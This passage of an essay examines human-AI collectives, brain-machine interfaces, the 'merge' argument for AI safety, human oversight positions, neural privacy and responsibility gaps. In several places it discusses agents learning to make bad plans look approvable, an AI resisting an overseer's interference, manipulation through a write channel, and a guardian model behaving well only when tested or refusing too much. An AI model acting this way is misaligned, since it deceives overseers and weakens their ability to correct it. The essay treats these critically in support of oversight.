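When the AI was wrong, the average person was right 43.5% of the time. Majority votes were also right less than half the time, at 46.5% for pairs and 42.6% for groups of eight. Larger groups did slightly worse, as expected when each member is more likely to be wrong than right. Confidence was little help, since even people who reported very high confidence were right only about 58% of the time. Using brain signals alone improved accuracy over the majority vote by almost 26 percentage points.

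Baker and colleagues think the brain signals helped because people's visual systems had registered the object correctly before the AI's cue overrode that information. On average, EEG from the back of the head differed between targets and non-targets even when people followed the wrong cue. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because an average over many trials can show a clear difference that is too faint to use in a single trial.

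The brain-only method looks best only in the last column, and a working team would not know which of its decisions belonged there. Over all trials, it did about as well as reported confidence, which needs no EEG cap. The mixed method is more promising because it beat the simple majority whether the AI was right or wrong, so a team could use it without knowing which.

### How far to trust the result

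The study is a preprint, and its teams existed only in software. Participants never worked with a colleague, received a warning or had a chance to change an answer. Baker and colleagues had also predicted that the brain-only team would beat its best member, but it did not. With wrong cues, the best individual in each team averaged 82.6%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the team, because the researchers picked the best member afterwards, and some of that person's success on 26 trials would have been luck. But an organisation could plant known errors in the AI's output, see who catches them and give that person the final say. This would cost much less than eight EEG caps, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend planted errors for testing overseers.

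The statistical tests make the evidence look far stronger than it is. The paper reports 11.7 million simulated team decisions and a t-value of 245 for the difference between using brain signals and taking a simple majority. But the teams overlap heavily, as in the 2019 face-recognition experiment. All 24,310 eight-person teams are drawn from the same 17 people, and the wrong-cue results are based on about 440 individual decisions.

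It is also unclear which brain signals the decoder relied on. In one passage, the useful signals come from frontal areas involved in effort and control, and from variation over the motor cortex. But the paper's list of the most useful signals for the same condition consists mostly of signals recorded towards the back and sides of the head, about 270 milliseconds after the marker appeared. The discussion section is based on the second account. If the first is right, the decoder may have detected mental effort rather than what people saw.

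The paper also doesn't explain how the decoder's prediction of whether an answer would be correct became a team's vote of "target" or "non-target". If the researchers used the button press to convert it, the brain-only team still depended on the behaviour it was supposed to bypass. They appear to have applied each decoder to all of a person's trials, including those used to train it. Because they trained it on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and wrong answers were scarce, the training data probably included many of the wrong-cue trials. That would inflate the 68.3%. A test on new trials, with the decoders fixed in advance, would settle whether the figure is inflated.

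Baker and colleagues propose using brain signals as a channel for "implicit dissent", which would prompt people to think again when their signals contradict what they have agreed. Like the prompt suggested earlier for the doctor, this leaves the decision with people. But even if the result holds up, the value of such a prompt depends on how often the AI is wrong. In 1,000 decisions at the study's error rate, the brain signals of an eight-person team would contradict the AI 148 times, and 116 of those warnings would be justified. If the AI were wrong only 1% of the time, there would be about 46 warnings, of which 7 would be justified. The team would soon learn to dismiss them, and approval fatigue would return.

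Developers would also have to keep brain signals out of the agents' training. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which tired overseers approve too easily, the system treats their approval as success, and training then favours confident, easily skimmed plans that discourage scrutiny. An agent rewarded whenever nobody's brain showed dissent could likewise learn to make bad plans look familiar.

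### The argument that merging keeps people safe

Musk expects much more from BMIs than a prompt to look again. He argues that people will be safe from advanced AI only if they merge with it. A version of this idea is at least as old as 2001, when Stephen Hawking called for a direct connection between brain and computer so that artificial brains would add to human intelligence instead of opposing it, as Kurzweil (2001), in *Response to Stephen Hawking*, recounts. Tim Urban presented Musk's version in 2017, after interviewing him, in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*. Put as a series of premises, it runs:

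1. AI will become far more intelligent than people, and nobody will stop its development.
2. A far more intelligent AI that is separate from people may pursue goals that harm them.
3. How separate it is depends on how slowly people and AI communicate.
4. BMIs can make communication fast enough, and soon enough, for the AI to become part of the person.
5. An AI that is part of a person acts on that person's will.
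6. If billions of people have such an AI, neither a single AI nor a small group of people can dominate the rest.
7. Therefore, merging with AI protects humanity.

When Urban pointed out that a computer would still think far faster than a linked person, Musk agreed that a better link would not solve every problem, but he called it "directionally correct".

Sam Altman reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in his essay *The Merge* (2017). He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario", arguing that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. He would prefer one team whose members all care about each other's well-being. His argument doesn't require premises 3 and 4, because he thought people might merge with AI through electrodes or by becoming close friends with a chatbot. Both men now have a business interest in the idea through their companies.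 Altman's Merge Labs raised $252 million in its first funding round, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup*.

### Where the argument could fail

A person merged with an AI might contribute almost nothing to the hybrid. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) reports Hugo de Garis's argument that a computer could have so much more processing power than a brain that the hybrid would hardly differ from a pure AI. Kurzweil, who favours merging, accepted much of this. A mailing-list message, *Re: Hawking on AI dominance* (2001), quotes him as saying that the hybrid brain will ultimately be "99.999...% nonbiological". He thought linking brains to computers would let people keep pace with AI for only a couple more decades.

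The best reply is that a person can control a system even when machines do most of the computing. The relief team's leader adds only a yes or no to hours of machine planning, but the crew doesn't move without a yes. Musk similarly compares the AI to the cortex, which does most of a person's reasoning, and the person to the limbic system, a group of deeper brain areas involved in hunger, fear and other drives. The cortex is more intelligent, but much of its work serves those drives.

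This reply shows that a small part can steer a large one, but not that a person would steer a linked AI. The cortex and the limbic system evolved in the same body and die together, whereas an AI could continue without its user. Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest that an artificial extension that worked like the brain and joined it gradually might leave a person's values intact, while a very different kind of program might change them. Today's AI systems work very differently from the brain.

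A deeper problem with Premise 5 is that a link doesn't give an AI the same goals as its user. niplav argues that most proposals for merging amount to faster interaction. Someone at a keyboard can already give an AI feedback or inspect how it works, and an implant would only speed this up. If the AI's goals conflicted with the user's, the link could even endanger the user. An AI that single-mindedly pursues almost any goal has a reason to prevent interference, and a person who can override its decisions from inside the system is an obvious source of interference. The merge would therefore be safe only if the AI already had acceptable goals, and the safety would come from those goals rather than from the merge.

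Defenders can reply that the link would help give the AI the right goals in the first place. niplav considers two ways this might work. An AI could propose possible outcomes and read from the person's brain how desirable each one seemed, or a linked person could follow the AI's reasoning as it happened and object to anything suspicious. Both would be useful if they worked, but they are ways to train and supervise an AI, and neither requires it to become part of a person. Both would also depend on a very slow human supervisor. And a person's brain may not contain a clear record of what they ultimately value, as opposed to what they want at the moment.

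Musk acknowledges that timing is a weakness. He told Urban that digital superintelligence should not develop too far before people can merge with it. Since then, AI has advanced much faster than implants. Neuralink's implant is still in trials, and Silverman notes that the company's announcement of the ALS trial gave neither the number of participants nor a completion date. An implant for billions of healthy people would have to be far safer and more capable than one for a small number of people who cannot move or speak.

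AI might shorten the wait by speeding up the research, and OpenAI's collaboration with Merge Labs includes scientific models and tools for this purpose, according to The Decoder. But the same models would presumably speed up AI research too, and nothing suggests that they would help brain surgery and clinical trials more than software development. Altman's broader idea of merging avoids the wait, since he thought in 2017 that phones and social media had already begun the process. TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* quotes him as writing in 2025 that "the merge happens slowly". But people who rely heavily on their phones have little control over the companies that run the software. Altman complained in 2017 that phones and feeds were controlling their users, which is the opposite of what premise 5 requires.

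A write channel would also let the AI influence the person who is meant to control it. niplav points out that people have long practice at resisting manipulation through speech, but that the brain has no comparable defence against signals sent straight into it. Today's stimulators are too crude to change anyone's opinion of an AI. A link good enough to make the AI feel like part of the person would be much less crude, so the risk of manipulation would grow with the benefit.

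Letting the AI read brain signals but not write to the brain would prevent this kind of takeover. The AI could still influence the user through a screen, and would know more about how she reacted. But a read-only link would not be the merge that Musk describes, in which the AI's contributions arrive as the person's own thoughts. Supporters would have to choose between the safety of a read-only link and the closeness they expected to make merging safe.

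Premise 6 is plausible, because spreading AI widely would make it harder for one company or government to control all of it. Urban compares the result to a world in which everyone is Superman. But a balance of power prevents harm only if defence is about as easy as attack. If even one person in a billion used a powerful AI to release a deadly virus, everyone else's AI might not stop it in time. Spreading AI widely also doesn't require brain links, since people can have their own AI systems on ordinary computers.

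Some critics reject the goal as well as the reasoning. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that Altman's merge would itself end the human species. By contrast, Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* doubts that people could keep their collective grasp on the world without a closer fusion with machines. Part of this dispute is about which future beings would count as human. For safety, it matters more whether a merged person could still disagree with the AI, act on that disagreement and leave the merged system.

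### Voter, monitor or integrated member

How much protection a person provides depends largely on her position in the collective. She could vote alongside the agents, monitor them from outside with a veto, or join with them so closely that her judgement is no longer separate from theirs.

Voting is fast because people and agents can work in parallel, and it preserves independence if everyone votes before seeing the other answers. But it gives people little power over accurate agents. With the log-odds weights described earlier, it takes four people who are each right 70% of the time to overrule one agent that is right 95% of the time. That is reasonable when the agent's figure is correct and everyone's errors are independent, but it also means that people can't easily stop the agent in an unusual case where its record is misleading. People can also vote only on the questions put to them,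 so a vote doesn't stop an agent that exceeds its authority without asking.

A separate monitor can stop a bad order without outvoting anyone. Suppose the agents draft 100 orders, of which five are bad. A monitor with her own sources of information stops three of the bad orders, but she also spends time checking and mistakenly delays five of the 95 good ones. If she reads the agents' recommendation first and simply accepts it for half of the bad orders, she stops only one or two of them and causes much the same delay.

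A veto also works as a safeguard only when doing nothing is safe. If a hospital generator will fail at midnight, holding up the repair crew until morning could be as harmful as sending it to the wrong place. The collective needs to decide in advance what happens while it waits, and which orders are too urgent to hold.

Integration is the fastest arrangement because nobody has to stop, read and approve. In the merged mind that Wait But Why describes, a person whose AI solved a problem would say "I got it", and a disagreement with the AI would feel like an internal debate. This is a serious defect for oversight, because an overseer has to know which conclusions came from the agent so that she can check them against other evidence. If the agent's suggestions feel like her own ideas, she can't record her view before seeing them or treat them with extra suspicion. Five people linked to the same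 AI this way could all make the same mistake, each feeling sure they had thought it through alone.

Integration also rules out many of the safeguards that Mitchell and colleagues propose. An organisation can give a monitor breaks, rotate her to other work, have her practise without AI and bring in somebody with no stake in the result, but it can't easily do this with a person who is merged with an AI.

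| Position | Speed | Independence | Power to stop the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter | Fast, since people and agents judge in parallel | High, if she votes before seeing other answers | Little, because accurate agents outvote her |
| Separate monitor with a veto | Slow, since actions wait for her | Highest, if she has her own information and no stake in approval | Full, if her switch bypasses the agents |
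| Integrated member | Fastest, with no separate approval | Lowest, since she may not know which ideas are the AI's | Uncertain, because her objections travel through the shared system |

A collective can use more than one of these positions, as long as different people hold them. In the relief team as first described, the leader votes on where to send the crew and then approves the order, so she is checking a decision she helped make. It would be safer to give the approval to someone at headquarters who didn't vote, can telephone the hospitals and drivers directly, and has a switch that cuts off the agents' access to the dispatch system. That person might wear an EEG cap that prompts a second look, if such prompts prove reliable, but should have no write channel the agents could use.

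## Consent, privacy and control for the people who are linked

Members of a linked team have to stay connected for the system to work, whereas the overseer at headquarters can take off her cap and use the telephone instead. So far, people's brains have been linked only during laboratory sessions, so most of what we can say about long-term membership is inferred from single-user implants and ordinary workplaces.

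### Agreeing to a network that will change

Hildt (2019), in *Multi-Person Brain-To-Brain Interfaces*, examines the ethics of BrainNet, an experiment in which two people advised a third through magnetic pulses. She argues that everyone in such a network must join freely, and that both senders and receivers need to know which signals the system records and passes on. They also need to know how this could affect their privacy, control over their actions and sense of identity. She expects these conditions to be difficult to meet.

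Senders' privacy was manageable in BrainNet because they could transmit only a yes or a no. Hildt suggests that future links may have to stay similarly limited, because senders would find it much harder to control what a brain scanner picks up. These limits would protect senders but rule out the richer messages that researchers hope for.

Even a narrow signal can feed into decisions that a member never expected. Lyreskog and colleagues point out that in a network of thousands, no single member may be able to understand why the group made a decision. The group and its work can also change after a member consents. Suppose the relief team's doctor signs a consent form on Monday. By Friday, two engineers have joined, the supplier has updated the route-planning agent, and the government has asked the team to choose which villages to evacuate. The doctor's cap works as before, but she has not consented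 to any of these changes.

A surgical patient doesn't know the outcome in advance either, but the surgeon can say what usually happens and how often it goes wrong. Nobody has that information for linked groups. The doctor could instead consent to limits on which signals leave her cap, who receives them, what kinds of decision they influence and how long her permission lasts. The team would have to ask her again before changing any of these. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) propose a related safeguard, "dynamic consent", in which an AI pauses if the user seems confused or under pressure and continues once she understands. But approval fatigue could set in here too if the agents change every week.

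Receivers need control over what they receive, from whom and when. Hildt imagines blocking a sender with something like social media's "dislike" button. Some authors would protect receivers through a right to mental integrity, which guards the brain against harm, but Hildt thinks consent offers more because it also covers harmless signals that a person doesn't want. For example, the doctor shouldn't have to see a flash meaning "the plan has changed" during dinner, even if it does no damage.

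Someone who can't speak or move has a lot to lose by refusing a BMI. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) argues that withholding one that could plausibly restore communication is not ethically neutral. This is a good reason to offer the device, but a patient who needs it that much might accept terms that other people would reject, such as letting the company keep her recordings. Companies could avoid exploiting that need by offering the same device to patients who refuse to share their data.

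### Whose idea it was

A member may be unable to tell whether an intention that arises in the network is her own, a problem that Lyreskog and colleagues call opaque ownership. Lyreskog adds in *How Brain-to-Brain Interfaces Will Make Things Difficult for Us* that she might not know whether she is working with a person or a computer.

BrainNet's receivers did not have this problem, because the screen showed whose answer was arriving and nobody would mistake a flash of light for their own decision. Hildt expects the origin of a message to be much less clear in a large network, and thinks receivers might find it almost impossible to decide independently. She suggests that a concept of "extended autonomy", related to the extended mind, might apply. But Otto can look at his notebook and see what he wrote, and a network member would need something similar, such as a record of where each signal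 came from.

Users of a poorly integrated BMI often feel alienated from it, and Lyreskog and colleagues note that this feeling tends to fade once users have had time to adjust. But a user who has stopped noticing the device may also fail to notice when it does something she didn't intend.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe a future robotic arm that detects a paralysed user's brain preparing to reach before she is aware of deciding to. An arm that started moving at that point would be faster, but it might move before she had made up her mind. In their design, the early signal only makes the arm more responsive, and it moves only after it detects a conscious intention. The system also checks whether the early signals match what she goes on to do. This would preserve her control if a decoder could reliably distinguish preparation from a conscious decision, which they assume it can.

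### Signals that nobody meant to share

People have much less control over what an electrode picks up than over what they say. Hildt draws on a "right to brain privacy", proposed by Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno in 2017, which would protect people's brain data from unauthorised access and leaks.

The privacy risk depends on the type of recording. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that consumer EEG headsets give only rough estimates of states such as stress or focus, and that no current system can read arbitrary thoughts without a cooperative user and a lot of training. They worry that treating all neural data as equally sensitive would hold back research for little benefit.

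Stored recordings are a greater concern, because later software may extract more from them. Researchers now train "brain foundation models" on large collections of recordings and adapt them to new tasks with little extra data. BrainWave, for example, was trained on more than 40,000 hours of recordings and helps diagnose conditions including epilepsy and Alzheimer's disease. An employer that kept a team's raw EEG to estimate confidence might later be able to screen the members for illness. Deleting the raw signal as soon as the decoder has produced its estimate would prevent this.

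### Leaving, and having to leave

A person can take off an electrode cap in seconds, but removing an implant may require surgery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that long use could also change the brain and make the user more dependent on the device. Lyreskog and colleagues therefore want assessments of any collective mind to ask whether joining is reversible. Withdrawing a member's past data may be harder than disconnecting her, because engineers cannot easily remove one person's influence from a trained model.

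Her colleagues may also depend on her. Hildt imagines tasks that succeed only if every member contributes correctly. If one resignation could stop the whole system, her colleagues would have a reason to press her to stay. Designers could reduce this pressure by building the system to work with one member missing.

A person can also lose a link she wants to keep. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe an Australian woman with epilepsy whose implant predicted her seizures. The company behind the implant collapsed and she had to have it removed, which she described as "taking away a part of me". Someone who depends on such a device needs a guarantee of maintenance as well as a right to leave.

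### Ordinary teams, armies and phones

Many of these problems are familiar. Recruits join an army without knowing what orders they will get, and people leave meetings unsure who first had an idea. Phones record where their owners sleep, and people find it hard to give up a messaging service that all their friends use. Seen this way, brain links raise old questions in a stronger form, and existing rules on research, employment and surveillance are a sensible place to start.

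For present devices, this reply is mostly right. A person's messages reveal far more about her than a list of confidence estimates does. But although she can stay silent in a meeting, she can't withhold her EEG signals while wearing the cap. Stimulation can also act before the receiver has considered the message. In the experiment by Rao and colleagues, the magnetic pulse moved the receiver's hand whether or not he agreed with the sender. The comparison also doesn't show that brain links are acceptable, because armies and phone companies may already ask too much of people.

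### An analyst whose doubts go on file

Suppose an army employs analysts to mark vehicles in drone footage as hostile or harmless. Each analyst wears an EEG cap, and the army logs the confidence decoded from the EEG for every decision. One analyst makes 200 decisions a day.

A single confidence reading reveals little about a linked person, since decoded confidence in the Essex face-recognition experiment was only slightly higher for right answers than for wrong ones. But averages become more precise as readings accumulate. If a person's readings have a standard deviation of 0.15 and vary independently, the average of 1,000 readings in a week has a standard error of about 0.005, so a fall of 0.03 from one week to the next would stand out.

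The army would know that something had changed, perhaps before the analyst did, but not whether the cause was harder footage, poor sleep, doubts about the mission or a decoder that had drifted. It could also see when she had agreed with her commander despite being unsure. The army might use the log to give her a break or send difficult images to a second analyst, but also to decide whom to promote.

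A soldier may have no right to refuse the cap, and a civilian may have to give up her job to refuse it. Even if the army called the cap voluntary, an analyst who declined while nine colleagues accepted might look as though she had something to hide. The program would also have to weight her vote without a confidence estimate. If it assumed 50% confidence, the log-odds rule would give her vote no weight. She would be much freer to refuse if she could type in her confidence instead and keep the same pay, duties and prospects.

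Suppose she wears the cap, but her decoder usually returns a confidence of 0.55 while those of her four teammates return 0.8. Her vote has a log-odds weight of 0.20, and each of theirs has 1.39. She can change the result only if the other four split evenly. If they are each independently right 80% of the time, they split evenly in about 15% of decisions. Real confidence estimates vary, so exact ties would be rarer and she would have even less influence. She might reasonably stop trying, which would make her less accurate and seem to justify the low weight.

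The low weight might not be her fault, because EEG decoding works poorly for some people. If the decoder cannot read her signals, it will return middling estimates however good her judgement is. BrainNet's unreliable senders could also have answered correctly every time and still lost influence, because the software changed many of their answers.

Lyreskog and colleagues warn about unequal networks in which a few participants receive all the data and the rest mainly supply it. The army's system would be such a network unless the analyst could see her own log and the weight the system gives her input. She should also be able to challenge that weight by taking a test that doesn't involve the decoder.

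### If someone breaks into the link

An attacker who gained access to a read channel could spy on a member, change what she appeared to think, or wait for a moment when everyone on the team was unsure. Rafferty (2021) lists identity theft, stolen passwords and blackmail among the dangers that earlier researchers identified.

Changing the readings could be even more damaging. In the relief team's original vote, the city won by 0.8 to 0.4, with each vote weighted by how far its confidence exceeded 0.5. If an attacker raised the confidence estimates for two valley voters from 0.6 to 0.9, the valley's total would rise to 1.0 and the crew would go there. The members might not notice, because nobody's vote would have changed.

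An attacker who compromised the write channel could send a false signal or block a real one. They could also harm the receiver directly by removing the limits on how strong or frequent the pulses are. Rafferty adds that stimulation can affect movement, pain, emotions, desires and memory, although much of this requires electrodes deep in the brain.

| Protection | How it would work | What it would not prevent |
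|---|---|---|
| Processing on the device | The cap decodes the signal and sends only the confidence estimate | Tampering with the estimate on its way, unless the cap also signs it cryptographically |
| Separate permission to write | The software that reads cannot start stimulation, and the hardware limits each pulse | Misuse by someone who has permission |
| Physical disconnection | The wearer can cut the power with a switch | Loss of speech for someone who talks through the device |

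These protections fail if an attacker has tampered with the hardware. Bhattacharjee and colleagues expect future devices to combine chips from several suppliers, any of which could secretly copy data or bias the results. They propose restricting what each chip can access and controlling how the chips communicate.

These measures would also do little against the organisation that runs the system. The short online comment *The Borg are coming* points out that whoever designs and installs an implant decides where it reads and writes. The same technology could therefore support a group whose members had all agreed to join or one whose members had no choice.

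### Whether two-way links could make dictatorship permanent

Rafferty argues that two-way BMIs would make lasting worldwide totalitarianism more likely. His argument has six steps:

1. Read channels will reveal dissent, including dissent that people hide.
2. Write channels will allow a state to punish dissenting thoughts as they occur, or prevent them.
3. A state will be able to use such devices on most of its people, including its officials.
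4. A dictatorship with this power will be safe from revolt, and nuclear weapons will protect it from invasion.
5. Free countries will still sometimes become dictatorships.
6. Because these dictatorships never end, eventually no free countries will remain.

The long-run share of countries that are dictatorships can depend heavily on whether dictatorships ever end. Suppose that each decade 5% of free countries become dictatorships and 20% of dictatorships become free. In the long run, 20% of countries will be dictatorships. If no dictatorship ever ends, the share approaches 100%, although after a century only about 40% of the countries that started free will have become dictatorships. If 1% of dictatorships still end each decade, the share settles at 83%. If, in addition, only 1% of free countries become dictatorships each decade, it settles at 50%.

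The first premise goes far beyond current technology. Decoders need cooperative users, and dissidents would have strong reasons not to cooperate. But a regime might not need an accurate decoder, since people who believed it could read their minds might be too frightened to resist.

The second premise combines the ability to cause pain or fear with the very different ability to create loyalty to a particular leader, which is much harder. States can already hurt people in custody, so an implant would mainly let them do it automatically and everywhere, and only if it could detect the right thoughts.

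Rafferty relies on companies' plans and market forecasts for the third premise. Implants are still confined to small trials, but a state would need to fit millions of people with cheap, precise, two-way devices. By the time it could, AI that monitored messages and cameras might already have given it much of the same control without surgery.

The fourth premise leaves out the struggle for power within a regime. When a dictator died, somebody would have to inherit the controls, and the people who operated the system might use it to seize power. Free countries might also use BMIs to protect themselves, for example by checking that army officers were not planning a coup. That would be dangerous, because it would get a free country used to inspecting people's minds.

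Rafferty considers several defences. Countries could ban or stigmatise BMIs for non-medical use, though he notes that governments often abandon protections in a crisis. An export ban would be hard to enforce because the devices need no rare materials. Electromagnetic pulses or cyberattacks might free people by disabling their implants, but a pulse would also damage hospital equipment, and criminals could exploit the same security flaws as rescuers.

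Developers could also focus on devices that read brain activity without surgery and cannot write to the brain. Rafferty fears that good devices of this kind might increase demand for invasive ones. Even so, this precaution seems the most useful, because step 2 requires a write channel and healthy people currently gain very little from one.

### What the law protects

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to give special protection to brain activity and the information drawn from it. In August 2023, its Supreme Court applied this protection in a case that former senator Guido Girardi brought against the US company Emotiv over its EEG headset. The court ordered Emotiv to delete his brain data and held that it needed his specific consent to use the data for research, even in anonymised form.

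In the United States, Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. Protection for linked workers differs by state. California's law also covers employees of the businesses it regulates, whereas Colorado's excludes people acting as employees. Colorado's law also covers neural data only when someone uses it, or intends to use it, for identification. None of these laws applies to the army in the analyst's case.

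Three US senators proposed the MIND Act in September 2025. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study how organisations use neural data and where the law falls short, but would not give people new rights over that data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, has also been working on mental privacy.

UNESCO's member states adopted a nonbinding Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent and warns against using neurotechnology to monitor workers' productivity or build profiles of them. The analyst's log is close to these uses.

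Most of these measures cover one person's data held by one organisation. They provide much less guidance on how a group should weight its members' votes, what signals it may send into their brains, or what should happen when one member's data reveals something about another.

### A duty of loyalty to several people

A fiduciary is someone the law requires to put another person's interests first, such as a doctor or lawyer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues want similar duties to apply to AI in neural devices. They argue that users are unusually vulnerable because they cannot check how the AI interprets their brain signals and may not be able to intervene before it acts.

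One proposal includes a duty of loyalty, so that the system doesn't put the company's profit ahead of the user, and a duty of care, which covers testing, monitoring and respect for the user's choices. A duty of confidentiality would limit who sees the user's brain data. One AI model would decode the brain signals and suggest an action or data transfer. A separate "guardian" model would check each suggestion against written rules and block any that broke them. For example, if an advertiser asked for a user's EEG, the guardian should block the transfer.

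The guardian could fail if somebody impersonated the user, or if it learned to behave well only when examiners were testing it. It might also become so cautious that it overruled a user who understood the risks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that it should usually warn the user or offer a safer option instead of refusing. They recognise that a company under financial pressure could weaken its own guardian, so they want outside audits and laws that make the company a fiduciary. The legal duty is probably the more important safeguard, because a court can penalise a company but not a piece of software.

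The proposal assumes that each device has one user. In a linked team, loyalty to one member may conflict with loyalty to the others. Suppose the supply officer's EEG suggests that she is exhausted. Confidentiality is a reason not to tell her colleagues, but they are relying on her judgement and might make a dangerous mistake if they don't know.

Under existing law, a lawyer generally cannot represent clients whose interests conflict unless they give informed consent, which suggests that each member should have her own guardian. A trustee with several beneficiaries has to treat them impartially, and the coordinating program could have a similar duty. It can apply the same weighting rule to every member and give them equal access to their records, but it cannot favour them all, because giving one vote more weight leaves the others with less influence.

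The supply officer's guardian would then tell her about the exhaustion first. It would alert the team only under a rule she had accepted in advance, and would say she was unavailable for the next few hours without giving the reason.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that some legal traditions might include family and community in a person's best interests. That could be reasonable for a patient whose relatives help care for her. But an employer could present its own interests as the community's, so a member's guardian should owe the employer no loyalty, even if the employer pays for the system.

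## Who is responsible for what the collective does

A guardian for the group's members does not protect an outsider whom the group harms. Suppose a private security company is looking for a suspect at an airport. Five officers in EEG caps and a face-recognition network each judge whether a man in the crowd is the suspect, much as in the cyborg-groups experiment. A program combines their votes using log-odds weights.

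| Member | Answer | Confidence | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers A, B and C | Match | 0.7 each | 0.85 each |
| Network | Match | 0.8 | 1.39 |
| Officers D and E | No match | 0.6 each | 0.41 each |

"Match" wins by 3.93 to 0.81. Guards hold the man for nine hours, and he loses a €20,000 contract before anyone realises he is the wrong man.

### Who could answer for the false match

If any one of the four members who voted "match" had voted the other way, "match" would still have won. So none of their votes caused the harm under a test that counts an act as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. Richard Wright's NESS test instead counts an act as a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the harm. Three match votes were enough to decide the result and two were not, so each of the four votes was a necessary part of some sufficient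 set and counts as a cause.

A person can cause harm without being at fault for it. The officers gave honest answers after a brief glance, and none of them knew how much weight the program would give their vote. An officer who had been looking at his phone instead could be at fault. Lyreskog and colleagues favor treating responsibility in linked groups as a matter of degree, so an officer could be slightly responsible for the detention without being to blame for all of it.

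Even if the builder supplied a faulty decoder, the fault might not have changed the outcome. If officers A, B and C were only guessing, a correct decoder would have given their votes no weight, but the network alone would still have outvoted officers D and E by 1.39 to 0.81.

The developer could foresee that the network would sometimes match the wrong face, but not that it would match this man's. If the developer published accurate error rates and the company ignored them, the developer did little wrong. The developer would be much more at fault if it had known that the network did badly on faces like his and had not disclosed it.

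The company bears the most responsibility. It knew that hardly any passenger would be the suspect, yet it let the vote alone trigger a detention. If one passenger in 10,000 were the suspect, a vote of 3.93 to 0.81 would mean only about a 1 in 440 chance that this man was the suspect, even if every confidence figure were accurate and all errors were independent. The company could have put the starting odds into the program, or asked to see his passport.

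Only the group itself is left, and blaming it would in practice mean blaming nobody. On List's account, voters who never interact are not a group agent, and this group has no money to pay the man and no way to change its own rules.

### The responsibility gap

The case is easy because the company was careless. Suppose instead that it had used the right starting odds, tested the system every week and checked the man's documents, but the network had gradually changed its behaviour as it learned from new images. Everyone would have taken reasonable care, and an innocent man would still have spent nine hours in a locked room.

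Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Manufacturers and operators are traditionally responsible for what a machine does. Matthias argued that they cannot in principle predict what a learning machine will do, so it would be unfair to hold them responsible. One of his examples is a lift system that learns to shorten waiting times. Its maker may be able to prove that it will eventually settle on good behaviour, but cannot predict where it will send a lift on a given afternoon. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) adds the "many hands" problem, in which many agents interact to produce a collective action that is hard to attribute to any one of them.

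Peter Königs accepts that such gaps may occur but thinks we need not worry much about them. He would still blame any manufacturer, programmer or operator whose negligence, recklessness or malice led to the harm, and he wants engineers to do more to foresee and limit risks. A gap remains only when nobody was careless or malicious. In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) place him among those who think existing institutions can handle the remaining uncertainty.

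Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that nobody can coherently accept that a responsibility gap exists and be indifferent to it, just as nobody can believe in a calamity that bothers no one. This shows little, because something can be bad by definition and still be minor. His argument about incentives is better. If a machine's decisions are independent of its maker's choices, blaming the maker afterwards will not make the next machine safer. Society would have to act earlier, by keeping such machines off the market or by requiring somebody to accept responsibility in advance.

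However, Champagne means autonomy in a strict sense close to free will, and he acknowledges that nobody has built a robot with it. A face-recognition network is unpredictable in a much weaker sense. The company can't predict which faces the network will get wrong, but it can measure the error rate and decide whether that rate justifies locking people up. For such systems, Königs seems right that ordinary standards of care cover most cases.

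Part of the disagreement also comes from using "responsibility" to mean several things. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. The detained man may want someone to blame, but he may care more about an explanation, a public inquiry or a change that protects the next passenger. He also wants his €20,000, and under strict liability a court can order a company to pay compensation even if no one was at fault.

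### The Accountability Incompleteness Theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga claim to prove that for some human-AI collectives no acceptable way of dividing responsibility exists. They represent a collective as a network of people and AI agents, with an arrow wherever one member's output influences another's state or action. A causal model determines how their combined actions lead to outcomes. A division of responsibility gives each member a share of each type of outcome, and it has to meet four requirements:

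- *Attributability.* A member gets a share only if their action affected the outcome.
- *Foreseeability.* A member's share cannot exceed the probability with which they could have predicted the outcome, given what they did and knew.
- *Non-vacuity.* At least one member gets a share above some minimum.
- *Completeness.* The shares add up to 100%.

The trouble comes from feedback loops that include both people and AI agents. The airport vote has no such loop, because each answer goes only to the program. Suppose the company changes the system so that an officer accepts or rejects the network's matches, and a second AI agent uses her responses to adjust how readily the network declares a match. The network now influences the officer, she influences the second agent, and that agent influences the network.

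The theorem also depends on how independent the AI agents are. *Executive autonomy* is the share of an agent's behaviour that comes from its own policy instead of one aligned with its human supervisor. *Epistemic autonomy* measures how little its beliefs have in common with the supervisor's:

epistemic autonomy = 1 − (information shared by the agent's and the supervisor's beliefs) / (total uncertainty in the agent's beliefs)

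An agent's compound autonomy is its executive autonomy multiplied by its epistemic autonomy. For instance, an agent with an executive autonomy of 0.9 and an epistemic autonomy of 0.8 has a compound autonomy of 0.72. The collective's score is the lowest compound autonomy of any AI agent in a mixed loop.

C<sub>min</sub> is the smallest loop that contains at least one person and one AI agent, and |C<sub>min</sub>| is the number of members in it. The theorem states that no division can meet all four requirements if the collective's score is above

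1 − 1/|C<sub>min</sub>|

The threshold is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5 for a loop of two, such as one officer and one agent that respond to each other, and 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67 for the airport's loop of three.

If both AI agents in the airport loop have a compound autonomy of 0.72, the proof goes as follows:

1. Some outcomes depend only on how the three members of the loop respond to one another. By attributability, nobody outside the loop can have a share of them.
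2. Each member's prediction has to pass through an agent whose behaviour is 72% hidden from them, so nobody can foresee the outcome with a probability above 28%.
3. By foreseeability, each member's share is at most 28%, and the three shares add up to at most 84%.
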